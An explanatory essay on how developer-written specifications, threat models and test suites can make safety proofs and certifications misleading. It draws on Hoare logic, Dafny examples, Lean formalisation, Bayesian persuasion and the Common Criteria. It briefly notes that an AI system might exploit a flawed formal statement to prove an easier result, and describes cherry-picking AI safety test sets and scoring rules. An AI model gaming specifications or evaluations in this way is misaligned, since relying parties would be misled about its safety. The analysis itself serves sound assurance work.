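# Who writes the specification when a developer proves its own system safe

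## What a proof of safety establishes and what it leaves open

A proof of safety is an argument, usually one that a computer can check step by step, that a system meets its specification. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. Engineers have produced such proofs for an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library. When they can't produce a proof, they run tests instead. In both cases they check the system only against its specification, so the value of the result to anyone else depends on what the writer of the specification included and left out.

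The developer builds the system and offers the proof or the test results. The relying party, which may be a customer, a regulator or the public, bears the harm if the safety claim is wrong. The verifier is a program that checks mechanically whether the proof establishes that the system meets the specification. Much of its appeal is that it has no stake in the result, but it checks only the specification someone has given it.

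Asking that question requires up to three choices. Someone must choose the specification and the threat model, which lists the attackers, abilities and conditions that the claim is meant to cover. (If there is no attacker, engineers call this a model of the environment.) If the evidence comes from tests, someone must also choose the evaluation suite, which consists of the tests, their scoring rule and the pass mark. For a door with a password lock, the specification might be that the lock releases only after someone enters a valid password. The threat model might include a stranger guessing at the keypad but leave out an employee who lends the password to a friend. The evaluation suite might be ten thousand wrong passwords, with a pass if none of them releases the lock. A developer who makes all three choices can report a perfect result even if strangers enter the building every day with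 borrowed passwords.

### Preconditions, postconditions and admitted outputs

The usual form of a program's specification dates from 1969, when the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* combined a precondition, a program and a description of the result, now called the postcondition, in a single formula. The formula means that if the precondition is true before the program starts, the postcondition will be true when it finishes. The specification is the pair (P, Q), where P is the precondition, a condition on the input x, and Q is the postcondition, a condition on both x and the output y. A proof that a program M meets (P, Q) establishes that Q holds of x and M(x) for every input x that satisfies P. It establishes nothing about what M does on other inputs.

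Hoare's own worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The proved postcondition is that the remainder is smaller than y, and that the quotient times y, plus the remainder, equals x. Hoare called this a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness and acknowledged that the 1969 rules gave no way to prove that a program ever stops. When y is zero, this program subtracts zero forever. The theorem still holds because it covers only runs that finish. Dafny, a more recent programming language with a built-in verifier, closes this gap by accepting a program only if it terminates on every input that satisfies P.

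A specification can be loose in other ways, and Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, a study of specifications written in Dafny, give exact terms for them. For an input x, they collect all the outputs that would satisfy the postcondition: A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}. This is the set of outputs that the specification admits for x. For programs that always return the same output on the same input, they then define four properties:

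- A specification is strong if some input satisfies P and every input satisfying P has exactly one admitted output.
- It is weak, in the technical sense, if some input satisfying P has more than one admitted output.
- It is vacuous if no input satisfies P. Every program then meets it.
- It is infeasible if some input satisfying P has no admitted output. No program can then meet it.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studies how well specifications match the requests behind them, and its example of sorting a list shows how the definitions work. A customer asks for a program that sorts lists of whole numbers. The developer lets P be true of every list and takes Q to be "the output is in increasing order", meaning that each number is at least as large as the one before it. The developer then writes an ordinary sorting program and proves that it meets (P, Q).

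The verifier also accepts a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers out of order, so Q holds whatever the input was. For the input [3, 1, 2], the admitted set contains the answer the customer wants, [1, 2, 3], but also [], [7], [1, 1, 1, 1] and every other sorted list.

The missing clause is that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With this clause added, Q is false when the program returns the empty list for [3, 1, 2], because the empty list has no 3 in it. The proof has to cover every list, so this one failure is enough to show that the program doesn't meet the specification. The only list left in A([3, 1, 2]) is [1, 2, 3]. Without the words "each the same number of times", [1, 2] would pass as a sorted version of [2, 1, 2], and a program that removed duplicates would meet the specification.

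Small changes to the same example produce all four properties:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Admitted outputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any list | Increasing order | For [3, 1, 2], every increasing list, including [] | Weak |
| Any list | Increasing order, with the same numbers the same number of times | For [3, 1, 2], only [1, 2, 3] | Strong |
| Any list | As in the row above, but each number must be larger than the one before | For [2, 2], none | Infeasible |
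| A list with fewer than zero items | Any condition | No valid input exists | Vacuous |

The technical sense of "weak" depends only on how many outputs a specification admits, not on whether anyone would object to them. A route planner's specification that admits any route under ten kilometres is technically weak, though customers may be happy with every such route. The plain term "weak specification" is best kept for one that also admits behaviour the relying party would reject, because that is what matters to the relying party. The first sorting specification is weak in both senses.

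A technically strong specification can still describe the wrong behavior. Amster and colleagues give the example of a program that should remove the first item of an array. Its postcondition fully specifies the output, but as the array without its last item. A program that removes the last item therefore passes verification, and one that does what the customer asked for would fail.

### When a proof reassures

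Let W be what the relying party wants of the system's output, and let E be what is true of the environment where the system will run. A proof that the system meets (P, Q) gives the relying party grounds for confidence if two further things hold:

1. E implies P. Every input that arises in use satisfies the precondition, and so does anything else that the proof takes for granted.
2. Given E, Q implies W. Every output that the specification admits is one that the relying party would accept.

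The proved specification must imply what the relying party wants, in the environment where the system will run. Hoare's "rules of consequence" extend a proved result to any postcondition that follows from the original one, and to any precondition that implies the original one. The full argument therefore has three links: from E to P, from P through the program to Q, and from Q to W. The developer's proof supplies the middle link, which is the only one the verifier checks. In the sorting example the last link fails, because "increasing order" does not imply "the same numbers in increasing order".

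The verifier cannot check the outer links because neither E nor W is among its inputs. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, has the same limit. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

A specification that asks for too much can be caught when the proof fails. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows all the numbers to be zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and any attempt to prove it will fail. If a specification asks for too little, the proof is easier than it should be, and whoever wrote the specification gets no such warning.

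For most systems that people rely on, even a careful developer cannot write W into the specification. Requirements engineers worked out why in the 1990s. Jackson (1997) argued in *The meaning of requirements* that a requirement is a condition on the environment, the part of the world outside the machine. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that lets a programmer build the machine without knowing anything more about that world. Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, calls the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

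The password lock shows why the requirement and the specification differ. In Easterbrook's (2004) *What are requirements?*, the requirement is that only authorised people enter the building. The lock can detect keystrokes but not who is authorised, so the specification can mention only passwords. Meeting the specification therefore satisfies the requirement only if people remember their passwords and keep them secret. Easterbrook suggests that the system might work well in an office but fail entirely in a care home whose residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. The program and its proof are the same in both buildings, and the only difference is in E, which includes these facts about the people.

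The environment also includes the computer that runs the program. Hoare noted that computers differ in what they do when a sum exceeds the largest number they can hold. Some keep the result at the maximum, while others wrap round to zero. A proof that relies on the first behaviour does not apply to a computer with the second. Hoare proposed stating the assumption as a precondition, so that anyone moving the program to another machine could find it. This helps only readers who can see the preconditions and know which machine is in use.

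Easterbrook distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a program satisfies a precise specification, which is an objective matter that a machine could in principle decide. Validation includes checking whether anyone has discovered all the relevant requirements and facts about the environment, and no proof of the program bears on that.

Tests need both outer links and one more, the relying party's belief that the system behaves the same way on untested inputs. A proof covers every input that satisfies P, while an evaluation suite covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. In 1969 Hoare described programmers' habit of trying a reasonable variety of cases, seeing the program work, and concluding that it always will.

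### A statement that the prover did not choose

Mathematics offers a contrast. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could have read in the time available. Yet the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts review.) They could do this because the length of a proof does not matter once a verifier has accepted it. People still had to judge the statement being proved, but Bernhard Riemann had fixed that in 1859.

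The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces Mathlib's version, which takes up two lines: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Those lines come from an earlier project to build up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, not from Alpöge. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes that project.

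The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that Loeffler first announced did not exclude s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean functions must return something for every input, so Mathlib's version returns an arbitrary number. If that number had been zero, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians, K. Buzzard and J. Ellenberg, noticed the gap in a public discussion. A computation that Loeffler and Stoll call "lengthy and quite delicate" showed that the value is about −0.98, so the omission had done no harm. They warn that an AI system might exploit an oversight like this to prove or disprove a similar but much easier statement, and that mathematicians might believe the real conjecture had been settled.

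Specialists who had no part in the proof had therefore written, criticised and repaired the statement before the proof arrived. The remaining task was to check that the 17 million lines proved exactly that statement. Two of the four criteria that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied concern the statement. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition. The community also wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. They were identical, so nobody had substituted an easier definition of the zeta function under the same name.

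Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check and explained in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* why the formal statements mean what number theorists take them to mean. Five days after the first release, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Almost everything changed except the theorem statements, which Rubinstein reports are identical.

It is less clear what a proof establishes when the prover also supplies the formal statement. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but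 a reader who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would have wrongly believed that the verifier had checked the paper's main result.

Xena's other example is a proof of the classification of finite simple groups by a system from the company Axiom. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the crucial ones. The author considers the system's success in proving the statement the best evidence that the statement is right. This inference is reasonable for the classification, because a mistake in a list of all the finite simple groups would probably make the theorem false. It does not hold for a safety specification that a developer has written for its own product, because the more likely mistake there is an omission, like the missing clause in the sorting example,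 and an omission makes the proof easier to find.

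## How a developer can choose a specification that is easy to satisfy

A developer can make a proof easier without lying by choosing what to require, what to assume and what to test. Every line of the specification, the threat model and the test report can be true, and the relying party can still end up with a system it would have rejected.

### A postcondition that requires little

Silva and colleagues found an example in VeriEquivBench, a public collection of programming problems with solutions and specifications in Dafny. A program called AddMinimumRungs takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and dist, the longest step a climber can take. It should return the smallest number of extra rungs the climber needs to get from the floor to the top.

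The precondition sensibly requires that there is at least one rung, that dist and all the heights are whole numbers of at least 1, and that each rung is higher than the one before. The postcondition requires only that the result is at least 0.

The program goes up the ladder and, for each gap wider than dist, adds (gap − 1) ÷ dist, rounded down, to the result. For example, a climber who can step at most 2 needs three steps to cross a gap of 5, which takes (5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 2 new rungs.

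For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and dist set to 1, the program returns (463 − 1) ÷ 1 = 462, which is correct. If one line that sets the result to 0 replaces the whole program, Dafny still accepts it, because the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. Silva and colleagues built a tool that found this replacement automatically. The tool had Dafny verify both programs against the same specification and then ran both on the same ladder, and they returned 462 and 0.

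For this ladder, the specification allows any output in {0, 1, 2, 3, …}, so a program that always answers one million would also pass. Anyone who trusted the one-line program would start climbing a ladder whose first step is 463 times longer than they can manage.

A better postcondition would require that adding the returned number of rungs can bring every step down to dist or less, which excludes 0, and that no smaller number can, which excludes a million. Proving this means reasoning about every way of adding rungs to every possible ladder, whereas proving that the result is at least 0 only requires showing that the program starts at 0 and never subtracts.

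The original program returns the right answer, so its first users lose nothing. But the proof would not protect them from a later version that gets the answer wrong.

### A precondition that excludes the hard inputs

If the customer insists on the better postcondition, the developer can still add a precondition that no gap on the ladder is wider than dist. Ladders that meet this precondition need no extra rungs, so the one-line program satisfies the full specification. The specification is strong in the technical sense, since it allows exactly one output for each valid input, but it excludes every ladder that needs more rungs.

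A precondition can also exclude every input, even by accident. AddMinimumRungs already requires every rung to have a height of at least 1. A colleague who thinks of the floor as the lowest rung might add the condition that the lowest rung has height 0. Each condition is reasonable alone, but no ladder satisfies both. The specification is then vacuous, so Dafny would accept a program that always returns −7.

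The inputs that a developer excludes from a safety proof are often the dangerous ones. For example, it is much easier to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians if the developer may assume that its camera has detected them.

### A boundary drawn around the safe part

The developer also decides what counts as the system. Anderson (2008), in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, gives the example of smartcards for signing electronic documents. Smartcard vendors lobbied European governments to make businesses recognise these signatures. Several protection profiles for the cards followed. (A protection profile is a reusable statement of threats and requirements for a class of products, and it belongs to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products.)

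The card signs whatever the owner's PC sends it, so a virus on the PC can show the owner one document and send the card another. Securing the PC was too hard, so the profiles left it out. A card could therefore meet its profile and still put a valid signature on a contract that its owner had never seen.

### An attacker without the abilities of real attackers

Insurers run laboratories that approve locks and burglar alarms. Anderson describes how a laboratory may require a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but not require it to resist bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to make the pins jump. Bumping tools have since improved enough to be a major threat, so a burglar may easily open a lock that passed. Picks have improved too, and a lock that once resisted picking for ten minutes might now last two or three.

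Leaving an attacker out of the threat model has the same effect as adding a precondition, in this case that nobody bumps the lock. The assumption may have been harmless when the laboratory wrote its standard, but it later became false even though the standard hadn't changed. Some laboratories, including German ones, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved. Anderson found American laboratories reluctant to do so, perhaps because they feared lawsuits. Vendors who write threat models for their own products can leave attackers out just as laboratories can, and they have more reason to do so.

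### Tests and pass marks chosen after the results

If the evidence comes from tests, a developer can wait for the results before deciding which tests to report. Suppose an AI model gives a harmful answer to one request in twenty. A random set of 50 requests has about an 8% chance of producing no harmful answers (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). If the developer tries 20 such sets, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will produce no harmful answers. The developer can then publish that set and report that the model answered every request in it safely. Anyone who scores the same answers to those requests again will get the same result.

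The developer can also choose a lenient scoring rule. A rule might count any answer that begins with an apology as a refusal, even if the model goes on to give dangerous instructions. A pass mark of 90% means little if the developer chose it after the system had scored 93%.

### A label without its conditions

Most people never see the specification, only a grade or a word such as "verified" or "certified". Common Criteria grades, which run from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how rigorously an evaluator examines a product, not how much the protection profile demands of it. Anderson compares three profiles with the same grade, EAL4+. One, for health workers' identity cards, analyses physical tampering and other attacks in detail. Another, for smartcards in general, is mostly about keeping the chip's design secret, although most attackers didn't need to know the design. The third, for cash machines,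 omits many problems that were already well known when it was written. A buyer who compares only grades will think that all three offer the same assurance.

The wording of a label can matter as much as the grade. In late 2007 Anderson and colleagues showed that some PIN entry terminals were insecure, although the terminals had passed evaluation by both Visa and a Common Criteria (CC) laboratory. The British government replied that this was not its problem because nobody had registered the Common Criteria evaluation with it. The suppliers could still call the terminals "CC evaluated" but not "CC certified", a difference few people typing in a PIN would know.

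### Why a fully informed reader can still lose

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that these choices can sway even a reader who makes no mistakes and knows exactly what the other side is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the findings honestly to a judge. The same reasoning applies to a developer and a regulator.

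Suppose 30% of systems are safe, and neither the developer nor the regulator knows whether a particular system is. The regulator considers approving an unsafe system as bad as refusing a safe one, so it approves a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. The developer wants approval whether or not its system is safe. It chooses the test, the regulator sees how the test works, and the developer must report the result truthfully.

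Without a test, the regulator refuses everything, because 30% is less than 50%. With a perfect test, the regulator approves the 30% of systems that are safe. The developer can do better with a test that every safe system passes, along with 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

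A system that passes has a 30/60, or 50%, chance of being safe. At that probability, approving and rejecting are equally good for the regulator, and in the model it then does what the developer prefers, so it approves the system. A developer who wanted to be certain of approval could make the test very slightly stricter. A system that fails is certainly unsafe, so the regulator rejects it. The regulator therefore approves 60% of systems, twice as many as with a perfect test, and half of them are unsafe.

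If f is the share of unsafe systems that pass, the probability that a passing system is safe is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7f), which is at least 0.5 only if f is no more than 3/7. The developer wants f to be as large as possible, so it chooses 3/7. No other test can get more systems approved. The regulator's estimates of the probability that each system is safe must average 30%, its initial estimate, and every approved system must have an estimate of at least 50%. If a is the share of systems approved, then 0.5 × a cannot be more than 0.3, so a cannot be more than 60%.

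The regulator makes the right decision about 70 systems in every 100, approving the 30 safe ones and refusing 40 of the 70 unsafe ones. It would also have been right about 70 if it had refused every system without a test. All the benefit of the test has gone to the developer. The public is worse off in one respect, because 30 unsafe systems in every 100 are now in use, whereas none would be without the test.

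This test has the same structure as a weak specification, in that every safe system meets it and so do some systems that the relying party would reject. The developer controls how many of those systems pass.

The result depends on where the regulator sets the bar. If it approved only systems that were at least 90% likely to be safe, the developer could get only 1 in 21 unsafe systems approved. The regulator would approve a third of all systems, and a tenth of those would be unsafe. But the regulator would have to commit to the higher bar in advance. Once the developer has run the easier test, a regulator with these preferences has nothing to gain by refusing a system that is 50% likely to be safe.

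Real developers usually can't tune a test to let through exactly 3/7 of unsafe systems, and the regulator may learn things from other sources. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who cannot commit to reporting truthfully never gains more than one who can. The 60% is therefore the most a developer can achieve with a regulator who reasons correctly, though a regulator who misunderstands the test could do worse.

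### Whether sceptical readers force disclosure

An older argument in economics suggests that readers can defend themselves by assuming the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by giving the exact number.

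Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Economists call this unravelling.

Relying parties would have much less reason to care who wrote the specification if readers were sceptical of whatever it left out, but this argument needs several conditions that safety claims often fail to meet. A sceptical reader would assume that an unstated postcondition requires nothing and that an unmentioned attack succeeds. Any developer with a better proof would then hurry to publish it.

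Grossman assumes that an outsider can check the seller's statement after the sale at almost no cost. Anyone can count apples, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is too vague to check. A machine-checked proof does well by this standard, since a reader can run the verifier again. A claim that a threat model covers all "realistic" attackers is as hard to check as the doctor's.

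Communication must also be easy. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, say five test results out of a hundred. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the five most favourable results. The buyer correctly assumes that the other 95 are no better than the worst of those five, but never learns what they are. Formal specifications also strain a reader's ability to take everything in. For example, Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups relies on 5,600 lines of definitions.

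Readers can treat a developer's silence as a sign of bad news only if they know the developer has the information. According to *Certification Design with Common Values*, a paper on the economics of certification, Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure is only partial if some sellers do not know the quality of their own goods, because sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Suppose half of all systems resist a certain attack, and half of all developers have tested for it, whether or not their systems resist. The developers with good results, a quarter of the total, publish them. Of the three-quarters who stay silent, one-third have systems that resist the attack. If a developer's system fails the test and the developer stays silent, readers will therefore think the system has a one-in-three chance of resisting the attack, although the developer knows it does not.

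A developer can also avoid bad news by choosing a test that is unlikely to produce any. Kamenica and Gentzkow considered a version of their game in which the sender may conceal the result, but the other side knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports. The outcome is the same. In the safety version, a sceptical regulator forces the developer to admit every failure, and 60 systems in 100 still get approval. The regulator can make the developer disclose the results it has, but not the results of a better test that nobody ran. In this game, the choice of an easy test reveals nothing about whether the system is safe, because the developer makes it before knowing. In practice a developer often has some idea, so choosing an easy test might itself be a warning sign.

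A developer may have reasons to withhold information that have nothing to do with quality. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, others can put defences in place, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most when rivals speed up, so in the model they withhold more warnings whenever rivals are likely to respond. Silence is therefore sometimes not a sign of a bad product, but a developer with something to hide can always claim that it is protecting its lead.

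Finally, unravelling requires readers to be as sceptical of missing information as the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. People who rely on a safety claim may get very little feedback, because a flaw can go unnoticed for years before it causes an accident. Why unravelling fails is one of the main questions in Dranove and Jin's (2010) review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

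Incomplete disclosure can still be useful, but a supplier who chooses which measure to reveal could pick the benchmark on which its own system looks best. In the experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), the researchers made that choice. Participants decided, round by round, whether to hand a task to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Those who saw each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, were much better at avoiding the poor systems than those who saw neither. The benefit shrank when most of the systems were poor.

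### Deliberate choice, drift and honest error

There are several ways a developer could end up with a postcondition that requires only a result of at least 0. One developer tries to prove a stronger postcondition, discovers that the program is wrong, and deliberately deletes the clause that exposed the fault. A relying party who found out would call this deception.

Another developer means to prove the full specification but has a release date to meet. The team postpones the hardest clause, narrows the precondition to exclude a difficult case, and then ships with what it has proved. Each decision looks reasonable at the time, and nobody decides to mislead anyone. Anderson describes a similar process across organisations. A vendor wants a certificate for its smartcard from a government agency that has its own aims for the technology. The vendor then sells the card to a bank, which uses the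 certificate to shift the cost of fraud onto its customers. Anderson calls the crookedness an "emergent property", which arises as managers follow their own incentives, though none of them clearly commits a crime.

A third developer mistakenly believes that the specification is complete. This mistake is common even among people who have no product to sell. Silva and colleagues re-examined 218 Dafny specifications that human annotators had already judged, and found that 19 of the roughly 185 labelled strong were technically weak. A language model wrote the specifications in VeriEquivBench, which were supposed to be strong, but 252 of the 359 that Silva and colleagues could compare directly were weak, including AddMinimumRungs.

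IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of a service running on several computers, probably had an honest error in its specification. The specification did not require that a request sent twice take effect only once, which matters if the request is a payment. The program did guarantee this, so the omission hid no fault, though it may have saved some work on the proof. Silva and colleagues report that Fonseca and colleagues switched off the protection with a small patch, and the altered system still passed verification.

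Even honest developers will write more specifications that are too weak than too strong, because a failed proof exposes only those that are too strong. A weak specification is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, and a relying party who wants to know whether the weakness was deliberate has to look at earlier drafts and their dates.

Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out. A developer that registered its specification, tests and pass mark in the same way could not choose them after seeing the results. It could still choose an easy specification, easy tests and a low pass mark beforehand, as the developer in the persuasion game does.

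## The view that those who bear the risk should write the specification

Some security researchers would go further than public registration and give the relying party control of the specification. Anderson argues in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that evaluation is necessary and hard because one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. A developer that loses nothing when its product fails will want a specification that is easy to meet. The people who would suffer from the failure have a reason to insist on clauses the developer would rather leave out.

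*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) applies this argument to card payments. Banks, card schemes, equipment makers and customers share responsibility for security, but customers frequently take the blame for fraud. Banks ask courts to treat a system's certification as evidence in their favour, but often don't disclose the certification report. Customers therefore have to contest a certificate whose terms they did not choose and often cannot read. The paper concludes that when people other than a system's owner must rely on a certificate, "perhaps" manufacturers should not have a free hand in deciding its type and level. This proposal is more cautious than asking customers to write the specification, but it would stop manufacturers, who gain from an easy certification, from making that decision freely.

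### Ware's Responsible Authority

By the late 1960s, US defence agencies wanted to put secret information on computers that many people used at once. An early version of this view appears in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), in which a task force led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation set out how to certify such machines. Experts "acting for the Responsible Authority" would inspect and test each system. The Authority, who was the head of the agency that had to keep the system running properly, would decide how far the tests should go, so the decision belonged to an organisation whose own secrets were at stake.

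The task force proposed three types of certification:

- Design certification tests the safeguards built into the hardware and software. The task force wanted a team from outside both the agency using the system and the groups that designed and maintained it.
- Installation certification examines the equipment in place, including its communication lines, the operating procedures and the organisation that runs it.
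- Recertification repeats some of the tests periodically, and also after a malfunction or a modification.

A proof about a program can replace only part of design certification. Installation certification covers whether the environment meets the program's precondition. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the main later schemes certify only designs.

### The state as author and evaluator

The best known of these schemes was the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book, which the US government first published in 1983. The Department of Defense (1985) reissued it as a standard meant to give users a yardstick, tell manufacturers what to build, and give government buyers requirements to put in contracts.

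The Orange Book sorted products into classes from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). A C2 system had to control access user by user, keep an audit record and prevent new files from exposing data from deleted ones. From B1 upwards, the system also had to label information and enforce "mandatory" rules that users could not override, such as keeping Top Secret files from anyone cleared only for Secret. For A1, the developer had to use formal methods to show that the design of the security-critical part matched a model of the security policy. The state therefore defined security, and the developer had to prove that its design met that definition.

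Government staff also evaluated the products, at the taxpayer's expense, and Anderson describes the vendor as "the supplicant at the gate". The resulting class determined which classification levels could share a machine. A B3 system, for example, could hold Unclassified, Confidential and Secret information together. The rating did not authorise anyone to use the product. The Department of Defense required a separate evaluation of each system for its mission and surroundings, so the party relying on the system checked its environment as well as its design.

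### The vendor's own document

In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries agreed to replace their separate schemes with the Common Criteria, which changed who writes the requirements. The new scheme has four main terms:

- The target of evaluation is the product under examination, or the part of it that the vendor submits, in a stated configuration.
- A protection profile contains assumptions and objectives for its class of products, as well as threats and requirements.
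- The security target is the vendor's own document. It identifies the target of evaluation and lists the requirements that the product is supposed to meet, ideally by adapting a protection profile.
- The evaluation assurance level, or EAL, is the grade for rigour. EAL1 needs only functional testing, while EAL7 needs thorough testing and a formally verified design.

A profile might list the threat that an attacker enters false set-up data, and assume that the people who manage the product do so securely. The evaluation gives no assurance if any of them is careless or dishonest. The profile must also include a rationale that matches each threat to the objectives meant to counter it. Evaluators can check whether the profile is complete and consistent, but the Criteria do not require evidence that it corresponds to the real world. Anderson has seen several profiles that ignored published work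 on relevant vulnerabilities.

The Common Criteria let relying parties write requirements, because anyone may propose a protection profile, including a hospital, a government or a vendor. But vendors need not use these profiles. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, examined certificates that were valid in about 2012, concentrating on products at EAL4 with some additions (EAL4+). On average only 14% conformed to any protection profile, with higher rates for hardware than for software. For the rest, vendors had chosen their own requirements. A buyer could not easily compare two competing products if one vendor claimed protection for stored data and the other claimed control over who logs in.

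An EAL therefore means little until the buyer has an answer to the question Anderson advises asking, "against what protection profile?" For example, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) note in *sec-certs* that a version of Windows reached EAL4 for use by a non-hostile and well-managed community of users.

Anderson compares three EAL4+ profiles. The one for health workers' cards came from the German government and is thorough, tying each protection systematically to an objective. Another came from Eurosmart, a smartcard industry group, and is concerned mainly with keeping chip designs secret. The third, for cash machines, has no security policy by its own account. It leaves the developer to document the vulnerabilities and requires evaluators to confirm that the machine resists an attacker of "moderate" ability. The contrast between the first two fits the view that relying parties write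 better requirements, but the evidence is only a few cases chosen by one critic.

Shared profiles have since become more important. Kaluvuri and colleagues report that member countries had agreed to develop common profiles for each class of product. By 2023, Janovsky and colleagues described choosing an established profile as the usual practice. They add that profiles mostly come from collaborations, and sometimes from a single vendor, so relying parties do not necessarily write the shared profiles.

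Strict requirements do not solve the boundary problem that the signature smartcards had. Murdoch and colleagues describe the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant module in which banks kept cryptographic keys. It reached the highest level of FIPS 140, a US government standard, but the evaluation left out the software that controlled how people could use the keys.

The software was supposed to let a 112-bit key leave the module only if it was encrypted under another 112-bit key, because attackers could find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility. But a 112-bit key is made of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not bind the halves together. An attacker could have the module generate two 56-bit keys, find both by trying every possibility (which took two days in 2001), and join them into a 112-bit key. The module would then export the bank's other keys encrypted under that key, which the attacker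 knew. The government had written demanding requirements for the hardware, but what the banks cared about depended on the software.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described a way for the relying party to set the specification and leave the proving to the developer. A computer, called the host, is about to run a program from a producer it does not trust. The host is the relying party, because a faulty program could corrupt its memory. The method has five steps:

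1. The host publishes a safety policy. This contains rules about which operations are allowed and when, along with a precondition that the host guarantees when it starts the program and a postcondition that the program must satisfy when it finishes.
2. The producer writes a program and uses the policy to turn it into a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
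3. The producer proves the formula and sends the host the program and the proof together.
4. The host works out the formula for itself, from the program it has received and its own policy, and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
5. If it does, the host runs the program as often as it likes, without any further safety checks.

The host works out the formula itself, so the producer cannot substitute an easier one. The host also does not need to know who the producer is. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

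Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application needs. Running them inside the core of the operating system saves time, but a mistake there could damage the whole machine. The policy limited each filter to the memory holding the packet and a small scratch area, and allowed only forward jumps so that no filter could loop forever.

For example, suppose the host guarantees that every packet has at least 14 bytes, numbered from 0, and let n be the number of bytes. A filter that reads byte 12 produces the formula "if n ≥ 14, then 12 < n", which is true. A filter that reads byte 40 produces "if n ≥ 14, then 40 < n", which is false for a packet of 20 bytes, so the producer cannot prove it. The producer can repair the filter by making it check that n > 40 before it reads byte 40. The formula becomes "if n ≥ 14 and n > 40, then 40 < n", which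 is easy to prove.

The proved filters ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in an older system, which enforced the same policy by checking each memory access as the filter ran. The host still had to trust its own proof checker and policy. The proof does not protect against anything the policy leaves out, but the host, which wrote the policy, is also the one harmed by the omission and can correct it.

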